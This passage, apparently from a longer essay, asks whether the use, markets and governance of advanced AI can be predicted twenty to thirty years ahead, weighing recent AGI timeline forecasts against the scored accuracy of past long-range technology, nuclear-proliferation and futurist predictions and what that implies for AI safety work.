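# Can the deployment of advanced AI be predicted twenty to thirty years ahead, and what follows for safety work?

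## What would have to be predicted, and what would count as success

Transformative AI is AI with civilisational effects, such as doubling the pace of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable. Forecasts of when anything like it will arrive range from 2027 to the end of the century. AI safety is the research, engineering and rule-making that aims to keep such systems from doing serious harm. People now do this work on today's models, mostly inside or alongside today's companies and under today's laws.

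If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of today's uses, markets and institutions will still be there, but if it arrives in the 2040s or 2050s, it will be used, bought and governed in ways nobody has yet seen. The forecast horizon here, meaning the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns, is twenty to thirty years. The problem is worth working through for anyone who thinks so long a wait is possible, even if they don't expect it.

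People tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether anyone can predict, twenty to thirty years ahead, how people will deploy advanced AI. The second is whether the case for doing safety work today is weaker if nobody can.

Even if the deployment of advanced AI can't be predicted twenty to thirty years ahead, useful safety work may still be possible now. Brey (2012) points out in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* that engineers knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste however it developed. Someone could have started on the storage problem without knowing which countries would build reactors or who would own them. Brey (2012) also gives a reason not to wait in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, which is that a technology has become harder and more expensive to steer by the time its uses are plain. Conversely, a person who knew exactly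 how hospitals would use AI in 2050 might still find nothing useful to do about it in 2026, because the systems do not exist yet.

### Who expects a wait of twenty to thirty years

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the clearest recent long-range forecast. The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined strictly as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will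 agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

People often quote the date without the condition that AGI arrives at all. The panel gives an 80% chance that it arrives and, if it does, even odds that it does so by 2050, which makes about 40% by 2050. Drawing a straight line between the published points puts even odds without the condition in the late 2050s. The same rough arithmetic puts about two thirds of the probability after 2046 (counting "never"), but only about 15% between 2046 and 2056. So the panel is very unsure, and is hardly predicting that AGI will come in twenty to thirty years, even though the middle of its forecast falls around then.

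Panelists were forecasting what other panelists would agree on, rather than the outcome itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise a report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, after an error involving a question framed this way. The 2050 date may also be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasters against the previous eighteen months and found that experts had expected too little progress and superforecasters even less.

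In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025), a former researcher at the institute Epoch AI, put the full automation of remote work about twenty years off at the median, with roughly a 30% chance within ten. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people can do remotely, and that the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia would reach that sum in seven to eight years if it kept growing at its recent rate. But growth that fast usually slows, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and Erdil doubted that AI could speed up its own development through better software alone, without far more computing power and data. Because his argument is based on spending rather than test scores, it is closer to deployment than most arguments about timelines. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he expected an AI that could step into a remote worker's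 job around 2045. Erdil's estimate had already shortened a good deal since 2023, when, according to *AI Timelines*, his median for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs to become possible was 40 years, compared with 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo.

Small differences in definition can move a date by decades. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on a survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,580 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is very odd, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it. The researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the recent progress. A much smaller survey of 103 researchers in October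 2026 used a less demanding definition of AGI, the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at the level of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, and he thinks people should plan around that breadth. He gave the same median in July 2026 when he spoke with Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026).

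The forecasts with the shortest timelines have mostly been getting shorter. Earlier in 2026, by Forethought's account, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. In April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI progress. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working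 without AI. The group changed its forecast because METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

Others have also moved their forecasts earlier. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 he thought it might take five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments pay attention. Inc. Russia reported in late November that his colleague Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by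 2028 from 50% to 65%, but it did not give Legg's definition. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is more cautious. It gives a little under 30% for the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, almost double the author's earlier figure. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares well-known forecasters on one loosely shared definition, AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Everyone in it who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

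Only a minority of people who publish forecasts under their own names now expect a wait of twenty to thirty years. But that is still the median forecast of one serious panel, and even Kokotajlo gave it a meaningful probability in early 2026. That seems enough reason to ask what follows from it.

### From what a system can do to who answers for it

Most of these dates are for capability, meaning what a system can do when someone tests it, regardless of who uses it or for what purpose. Predicting deployment is a different task, and a system that reads medical scans illustrates the difference.

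A laboratory can measure the capability of a program that looks for lung tumours by counting how many it finds in images with confirmed diagnoses and how often it raises a false alarm. Its use is harder to determine. The same program might give a radiologist a second opinion, sort the queue so that urgent cases come first, or report directly to a customer in a pharmacy with no doctor present. Depending on the setting, a missed tumour could be anything from a nuisance to a death. Incentives also depend on who pays. A hospital that buys the program to save on staff wants speed, while an insurer that pays for each scan encourages more scanning. After a serious miss, a court has to decide whether the radiologist, the hospital or the developer is liable, and that decision determines who has a reason to check the output.

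The deployment context is how people use a system, the market it is sold in, and the institutions that own, oversee and regulate it. Nobody can infer it from a test score. One well-known forecast said AI would make radiologists obsolete, which is a claim about jobs, budgets and law as well as about reading images. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists that forecast among the misses.

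Ord makes the same distinction for far stronger systems. He told Wiblin that one mistake is to forecast what AI *could* do when the question is what it *will* do. He suggests that even a superintelligent system might begin like an exceptionally bright graduate, short of practical experience, tacit knowledge, relationships and other people's trust. He estimates that it could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job, before the system could fill senior positions. This lag alone could last as long as the whole wait Erdil expected.

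Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, has a scheme for judging emerging technologies that helps show where our ignorance lies. It distinguishes three levels: technology, artifact and application. A technology is a collection of related techniques that we can describe without mentioning any product. Nuclear technology, for example, is the set of techniques for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. Artifacts are the devices and procedures that people build with those techniques. Brey's nuclear examples include reactors, bombs, smoke detectors and x-ray imaging systems. An application is the use of an artifact for a particular purpose or in a particular context, or a way of configuring it for such a use. In the scan example, the methods for learning patterns from images are the technology, the program is an artifact, and unsupervised screening in a pharmacy is an application. Payment and liability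 also belong to the application level. Brey counts institutional arrangements among the things that vary there, though he doesn't separate use, market and law as the scan example does.

Uncertainty grows from technology to artifact to application because each level depends on more people's choices. At the technology level, Brey thinks it is enough to ask engineers, who know the techniques and can say which may come next. Anything inherent in a technique, like the radioactive waste, will appear in whatever anyone builds with it. An artifact depends on which of many possible products somebody funds and which other technologies they combine it with. An application depends on all of that and on buyers, users, competitors and lawmakers, so here Brey also wants to consult forecasters, historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Mistakes carry over from one level to the next, so someone who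 is wrong about which products will exist can't usefully predict how people will use them.

Brey (2017) later argued in *Ethics of Emerging Technology* that foresight tends to be more reliable over one to five years than over thirty, and that it works best when firms already have specific products in development. If several companies are building household robots, one can say with some confidence that people will soon own them, but whether robots will have superhuman intelligence within thirty years "probably cannot be known reliably". Brey based these judgements on examples because, as he says, nobody had yet tested foresight methods thoroughly. A forecast of AI deployment in 2050 has neither the short horizon nor the specific products in development that he considers favourable. It may also lack a stable technology to start from, which his scheme takes for granted. Ord notes in his Forethought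 essay that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the design on which they run.

Brey warns against assuming that the foreseeable issues are also the important ones. He thinks any ethical issues with nuclear technology in general, for example, probably matter less than the specific ones about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

### Four tests for a forecast of deployment

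Deployment is predictable, in the sense used here, if forecasts of it can be checked, beat a simple baseline, are calibrated, and are specific enough to change a decision. Without these criteria, the question is too loose to answer, since anyone can make a prediction.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this prediction comes without a definition, so nobody will be able to score it at the end of 2027. "AI will transform radiology" is also too vague to score. A more checkable forecast would be "By 2050, most chest scans in Germany will produce a report to the patient that no doctor has reviewed", although someone would still need to collect the figures.

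A baseline is a forecast that someone could have made with hardly any knowledge. Often it is a base rate, which is how often things of that kind happen. People easily neglect base rates. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a tumour, and a system that reads scans catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the 990 healthy people. It then flags 108 people, of whom 9 are ill, so a positive result means roughly a one-in-twelve chance of a tumour. The system seems very accurate, but most of its alarms are false because tumours are rare.

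Forecasts of uses also need to be compared with a simple baseline. If, for example, one in ten of the uses people propose for a new technology becomes important within twenty-five years, a forecaster who knows only this can answer "10%" every time. A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Always answering "10%" scores 0.09, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. An expert who uses elaborate scenarios and scores 0.12 has done better than someone who always answers "50%" but worse than someone who always answers "10%".

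Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events they give a 70% chance will occur. Assessing calibration takes many forecasts, so a single prediction about 2050 isn't enough, and someone who only forecasts that far ahead will wait most of a career for the first results.

Calibration alone is not enough. A forecaster who gives every use a 10% probability is calibrated, since one in ten of those uses does become important, but shows no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". In the medical case, the AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with a tumour than to a randomly chosen scan without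 one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a forecaster of uses, it is the chance that a randomly chosen use that became important got a higher probability than one that came to nothing. Saying "10%" every time gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. If a forecaster ranks every use correctly and then halves all the probabilities, the calibration is ruined, but the AUC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed.

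The demand for specificity conflicts with the other tests. "AI will be important in medicine in 2050" is checkable with a little work and very probably true, but it would not change what any safety researcher does. A team that believed the prediction about unreviewed chest scans would put more effort into systems that recognise when they can't handle a case, and less into screens that help a radiologist catch the machine's errors, since no radiologist would be reviewing the scans.

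Forecasts of deployment often take the form of a list of uses. Such a list can be judged on coverage, which is whether it named the uses that later mattered, and on weighting, which is whether it got their relative importance right. Suppose ten uses account for nearly all spending on medical AI in 2050, and a forecaster in 2026 named eight of them. Coverage is 80%. But if the list put robot surgery at the top and billing software, which came to take half the spending, near the bottom, a funder who divided a safety budget according to the list would have put most of it in the wrong place. A forecaster can also raise coverage simply by naming more uses. A list of two hundred will include most of what matters along with many uses that never happen, so a fair score has to count the uses that never happened as well as the hits.

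### The price of detail

A forecast specific enough to guide a decision usually contains several claims, and each added claim makes the whole forecast less likely to be right. A full deployment context for the scan reader might rest on five assumptions: that doctors still diagnose tumours from images, that AI reads the images without a doctor, that hospitals rather than patients buy the service, that insurers pay per scan, and that the developer is liable for errors. If each has a 70% chance of holding, which is generous for a forecast twenty to thirty years ahead, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Each would need a probability of about 87% for all five to be more likely than not to hold.

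Real assumptions are rarely independent. If insurers will pay for unsupervised readings only where the developer accepts liability, for example, those two assumptions will tend to come true together, which raises the joint probability. It can never exceed 70%, the probability of each assumption. If the assumptions work against each other, it can fall well below 17%, even to zero. The 17% is therefore only a rough guide to how far the joint probability falls, and a forecaster who wants a better number has to specify how the assumptions depend on one another.

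Adding detail to a scenario tends to make it more convincing even as it makes it less likely, which is why scoring rules matter. According to Lee, the *State of AI Report* counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if every condition holds. Under that rule, two of its previous ten twelve-month predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. The same arithmetic applies to safety work. On the figures above, a project that pays off only if all five assumptions about the scan reader hold has about a one-in-six chance of paying off, while a project that depends on only one of them has a 70% chance.

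## How accurate forecasts over twenty to thirty years have been

The accuracy of long-range forecasts can only be judged from those whose dates have passed, and researchers have checked surprisingly few of them. The best-known set is in *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

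### Technology forecasts for 2000 and 2020

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts had come true on time. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast on a five-point scale. Forecasts that had come true were rated 1 if remarkable and 2 if good. A 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant "just wrong", and a 5 was for forecasts that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast that seven judges rated 2 and one rated 3 would average 2.125 and fail.

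In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in each of the other eight fields, which included defence, aerospace, health and transport. Albright attributes this to sustained trends that computing and communications already had in 1967. Capabilities were rising and costs were falling, so a forecaster could often be right by extending those trends. One of the four best-rated forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers", and two of the four lowest-rated were about human hibernation.

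Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that some responsible expert thought each innovation very likely, and that they would probably agree about 90 to 95% of them. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, that they gave each one a probability of perhaps 65 to 90%. He rejected it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities with odds from one in six to five in six, so the odds for the main 100 must have been higher. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation 90% and 45 of them happened, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50%".

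Forecasts of military technology have done better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several authors published forecasts of the weapons and equipment that armies would have by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, put their average accuracy at 76%. The assessors were ten experienced military technologists, according to Kott (2019) in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*. They rated forecasts about information technologies, such as sensing, electronic warfare and command systems, 87% accurate, and forecasts about physical technologies, such as vehicles, guns and armour, 65% accurate. On a looser measure, which also credited technologies that had not yet arrived but were promising and had progressed significantly, the figure rose to 89%. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military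 technologies?*, restated the result for NATO as 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

The 76% appears to be an average of the assessors' ratings rather than a count of the forecasts that came true, so it isn't directly comparable with Albright's 45%. The forecasters also knew who the customer would be, an advantage that forecasters of civilian technology don't have. Kott notes that a major American defence programme commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. So researchers in the 1990s were probably already studying some of what armies would have in 2020.

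In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though the data could not explain why. One of the team, Carie Mullins, had written a longer report on related work for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), forecasters who extended measured trends were better at timing than those who relied on opinion.

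Luke Muehlhauser, who was studying long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought this team's methods were unusually transparent and commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts alone. Mullins delivered it in 2018, with a preregistered design. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser found the study's results hard to learn from, largely because of how people had made and recorded the original forecasts.

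Three groups of researchers, studying different sets of forecasts, all found that people predict information technology better than other kinds of technology. That is mildly encouraging for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, as long as the trends behind AI last as well as the trend in computer chips did after 1967. But none of the groups scored stated probabilities, so they could not measure calibration or discrimination.

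### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran a long study of political experts' forecasts, which mostly covered the next few years. In 1988 and 1997 he also asked some of the experts to give probabilities for outcomes 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports how accurate they were.

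Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four did so in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. Each group considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the probability that each would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would break away.

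Tetlock and colleagues picked these subjects because they change, but slowly. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions came out "yes", or 12%. The five were Pakistan and North Korea, each counted twice because both groups had considered them, and India, counted once. Nine of the 40 border questions came out "yes", or 23%. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Question and horizon | How often it happened | Always stating that frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
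|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The baseline in the third column is hard to beat because it uses frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half the baseline's, while the non-specialists' was only slightly lower than the baseline's. On borders, everyone beat the baseline, but specialists did no better than other well-educated people, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

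*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* is a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, who use "Meliorism" for the view that long-range forecasting is fallible but not hopeless. It reports that the specialists' nuclear forecasts had an AUC (a measure of discrimination) of 0.97 at 25 years, barely below their 0.98 at five years. The non-specialists' AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75. For Pakistan, North Korea and India, which did build bombs, the specialists gave average probabilities between 71% and 75%, while the non-specialists gave just over 50%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities to countries that could have built a bomb but didn't, with 1% for Taiwan and 6% for Saudi Arabia, compared with 7% and 14% from the non-specialists.

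This was a real change for Tetlock, who had earlier written that nobody had shown any ability to forecast politics ten years ahead beyond the very obvious. He and his colleagues now largely accept an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who commented on their work, that the spread of nuclear weapons has regular causes. A government needs the technical means and a strong enough reason to defy sanctions. A short checklist covers most of what matters, such as whether the government already has a weapons programme and whether it feels its existence is threatened. Borders change for too many local reasons for any checklist to help much.

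The 0.97 should not be relied on heavily, however. Tetlock and colleagues describe their samples as small and their measure of expertise as inadequate. The forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse for rare events, and 65% of all their answers were zero. They worked fast, at about one country a minute. The long-range questions were secondary to the main project, and the researchers chose subjects that forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting, in what turned out to be a quiet period. The researchers add that if every country had been as uncertain as Iran, to which the specialists gave 52%, expertise would have helped very little. The 25-year nuclear result depends on three countries, and the same forecasts would look much worse if North Korea's government had collapsed in the 1990s.

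The forecasters were also scored against only one course of history, which Tetlock and colleagues point out matters most for disasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-specialists put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73) and looked complacent. The outcome doesn't show whether the risk was negligible or the world was lucky.

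### Seven reasons why old forecasts teach so little

In 2019, before Tetlock's 25-year results existed, Muehlhauser looked for a track record of long-range forecasts and gave seven reasons why he couldn't find a usable one. People state long-range forecasts too vaguely to judge, and even precise ones can be impossible to check. Forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and they often had little incentive to be accurate. There is seldom a simple baseline for comparison, and few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others. The old forecasts also may not resemble the ones we need now.

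Vague wording affects all the technology studies. Albright's judges differed widely over how many of the 100 innovations had happened, and agreed least about ambiguous items such as new techniques for keeping fit. Some of the military forecasts were easy to satisfy. For example, a single model in service would fulfil the forecast that some tank munitions would be laser-guided. Mullins's 2018 collection includes a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

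Checking forecasts against what happened is a smaller problem, but it can be difficult even when a forecast gives a number. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed, and one started at age 15. The assessors for Kott and Perconti had to rely on open literature about military equipment, though they did not consider this a serious handicap. Tetlock's questions do much better on both counts, because a declaration and a test explosion are public events. Some cases were open to dispute, such as whether India was already a nuclear power before its 1998 tests, but recoding them changed the scores very little.

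Tetlock's study is much stronger than the others on confidence and baselines. Kahn and Wiener's 90 to 95% was a single remark about their whole list. Kott reports no stated probabilities for the military forecasts and no figure for what a naive forecaster would have scored, so it is hard to tell whether the 76% reflects skill or easy questions. Fye and colleagues, and later Mullins, did compare their forecasts with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find the model convincing.

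Nearly all of the forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the best-known long-range exercises, or their funders, ever checked the results. Tetlock's forecasters knew that someone planned to score them, but they had little reason to fear embarrassment because he had promised them anonymity and the results were 25 years away.

None of the studies can establish what makes a forecast accurate. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the forecasting method, but forecasters choose their methods to suit their questions. A forecaster can extend a trend only where one already exists, and subjects with existing trends may be easier to forecast. Tetlock and colleagues say that their comparisons are correlational.

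Muehlhauser worried that old forecasts might not resemble the ones his employer made when awarding grants. The mismatch is larger for forecasts of AI deployment, and its size depends on what the old forecasts were about.

### The futurists' hit rate

Muehlhauser's colleague Holden Karnofsky looked at similar evidence and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In 2022 he asked a small research firm, Arb Research, to collect predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and graded hundreds of predictions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* uses those made at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%.

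Arb also rated how surprising each prediction would have been when the author made it. Asimov got 10 of his 21 harder predictions right, and Heinlein got 1 of 17. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a telephone to read documents and look at photographs. Karnofsky thinks people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and that some of them look foolish only because they claimed far more confidence than that. He reads Kahn and Wiener's record the same way. On this view, bad calibration can be fixed and doesn't show that the future is unknowable.

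Separating the two faults seems right. Karnofsky concedes, though, that he can judge whether 45% is a good hit rate only by his own sense of how hard the predictions were. He cites two other studies with overall accuracies of 76% and 37%, and says that those numbers are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Luu, who writes about the software industry, reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. He used a Wikipedia list of futurists to avoid choosing them himself, and graded their predictions as written. None of the futurists with enough clear predictions to score got above 10%. Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting ever faster technological growth, got 7% on the same list of predictions that an admirer had cited to claim 86% for him. Volunteers graded a different set, the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, and found about as many true or partly true as false or partly false.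 Luu objects that counting "weakly true" as true rounds the results up. Even with that generous counting, Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, made twenty years ahead instead of ten, did much worse. False or partly false ones outnumbered the others by almost three to one.

When a hit rate can range from 7% to 86%, it depends at least as much on the grader as on the forecaster. Arb's grading has its own problems, and not all of them raise the forecasters' scores. A reader of Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. Many of the predictions had no date, and Arb usually assigned these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

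Luu thinks deep knowledge of a subject separates good forecasters from bad ones. His best examples are people inside the software industry, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. He admits he picked the successful forecasters from memory, which makes them weak evidence, and most of their clear predictions looked only five or ten years ahead. Karnofsky expects today's forecasts of transformative AI to do better than the novelists did, because people have put far more work into them and state their probabilities. Luu replies that adding probabilities at the end of a casual argument does little good. The record can't settle this yet, because no carefully argued 30-year forecast of that kind has reached its target date.

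### Forecasts of devices and forecasts of their use

Arb's grading separates predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. This distinction matters more here than the overall hit rate because the second group is the closest thing in any of these studies to a large set of deployment forecasts. Karnofsky does not report that group's results separately, but subtracting his figures for pure technology from his totals gives them.

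| Author | Right about technology alone | Right about technology in the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. Counting every ambiguous prediction as a miss lowers the combined rates to 42% and 31%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The gap is only suggestive, because nobody matched the two groups for difficulty and Clarke supplied most of the predictions. But it agrees with the impression in *Futurism’s Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had read many old predictions, that futurists are fairly good at judging what will be feasible but show little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which products will sell.

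The other studies contain far fewer forecasts about use. Kott and Perconti's categories are all about what equipment does, such as sensing, protection and firing beyond the line of sight. Muehlhauser quotes thirteen items from Mullins's 2018 collection. Five are about population, employment or carbon dioxide and involve no particular technology. Seven are about technology, mostly how well it would work or how much of it there would be. Only one is about who would own or run anything. Of the eight best- and worst-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list, three are only about whether something would work, namely long hibernation, short hibernation and cheap missile defence. Three more, about lasers, satellite broadcasting and cheap worldwide communication, describe a function, with at most a hint of who would use it. Two depend mainly on people choosing to use a technology that already existed.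 None of the eight is about regulation, liability or ownership. These are small samples of extreme or illustrative cases, so the proportions are only a rough guide, but the full lists are probably not very different.

"Pervasive business use of computers" is one of the two forecasts about adoption, and the judges put it among the best of the hundred. It specifies who would use the technology and roughly how widely it would spread. But it would have been just as true if every large firm had a single mainframe as if every clerk had a networked machine. Someone in 1967 who wanted to protect people from the harms of business computing would have needed to know which to expect, because a locked door protects a mainframe but not a network.

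The other forecast was that nuclear explosives would be used for excavation and mining, among other purposes, and it was among the four worst. The explosives existed, and nobody doubted that they could move earth. The open questions were whether people would accept the fallout and whether governments would allow the explosives to be used this way. Kahn knew as much about nuclear weapons as almost anyone, so a lack of technical knowledge can hardly explain the mistake.

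The only forecast about ownership in Mullins's collection, from 1983, predicted that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000. It directly concerns an institution, but nobody can score it because "large" and "significant" are too vague. A forecast from the same period about a communications satellite's data rate included a unit of measurement. Forecasts about institutions may look scarce in the scored record partly because they are harder to state in measurable terms.

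Luu gives the example of Patrick Dixon, a futurist who correctly expected telephone lines to become much cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Instead, people bought mobile phones and broadband. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg offered an explanation for why people fail to foresee how a technology will be used even when they foresee how well it will perform.

Tetlock's nuclear questions don't quite fit this pattern. In 1988 the bomb was more than forty years old, and the question was who would have it, which is much closer to deployment than to invention. So it is sometimes possible to predict 25 years ahead who will adopt a technology. But the forecasters had an existing device, a short list of candidates drawn up by someone else, and a decision with a few well-understood causes. Someone forecasting the uses of AI in 2050 has no finished technology to start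 from and must also write the list of uses. The AI questions most like Tetlock's are probably narrow ones, such as which governments will control the most powerful systems. The question of how hospitals will use and pay for AI seems more like the border disputes, where most cases depend on local circumstances and specialists had no advantage.

The record therefore gives some support to long-range forecasts of capability in information technology, and rather less to forecasts of use. None of these researchers scored a forecast of a full deployment context, which would combine a use, a buyer and a legal regime. None asked forecasters to list the uses of a new technology and say how important each would be, so there are no figures for coverage or weighting at this horizon. Forecasts of what people would do with AI itself are a separate record with its own problems. A proper test of the general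 question would have required someone in 1997 to ask a few dozen people for probabilities on what the internet would mostly be used for in 2022, who would profit from it and who would regulate it, and then to keep the answers for 25 years.

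## Why the uses of a technology are harder to foresee than its performance

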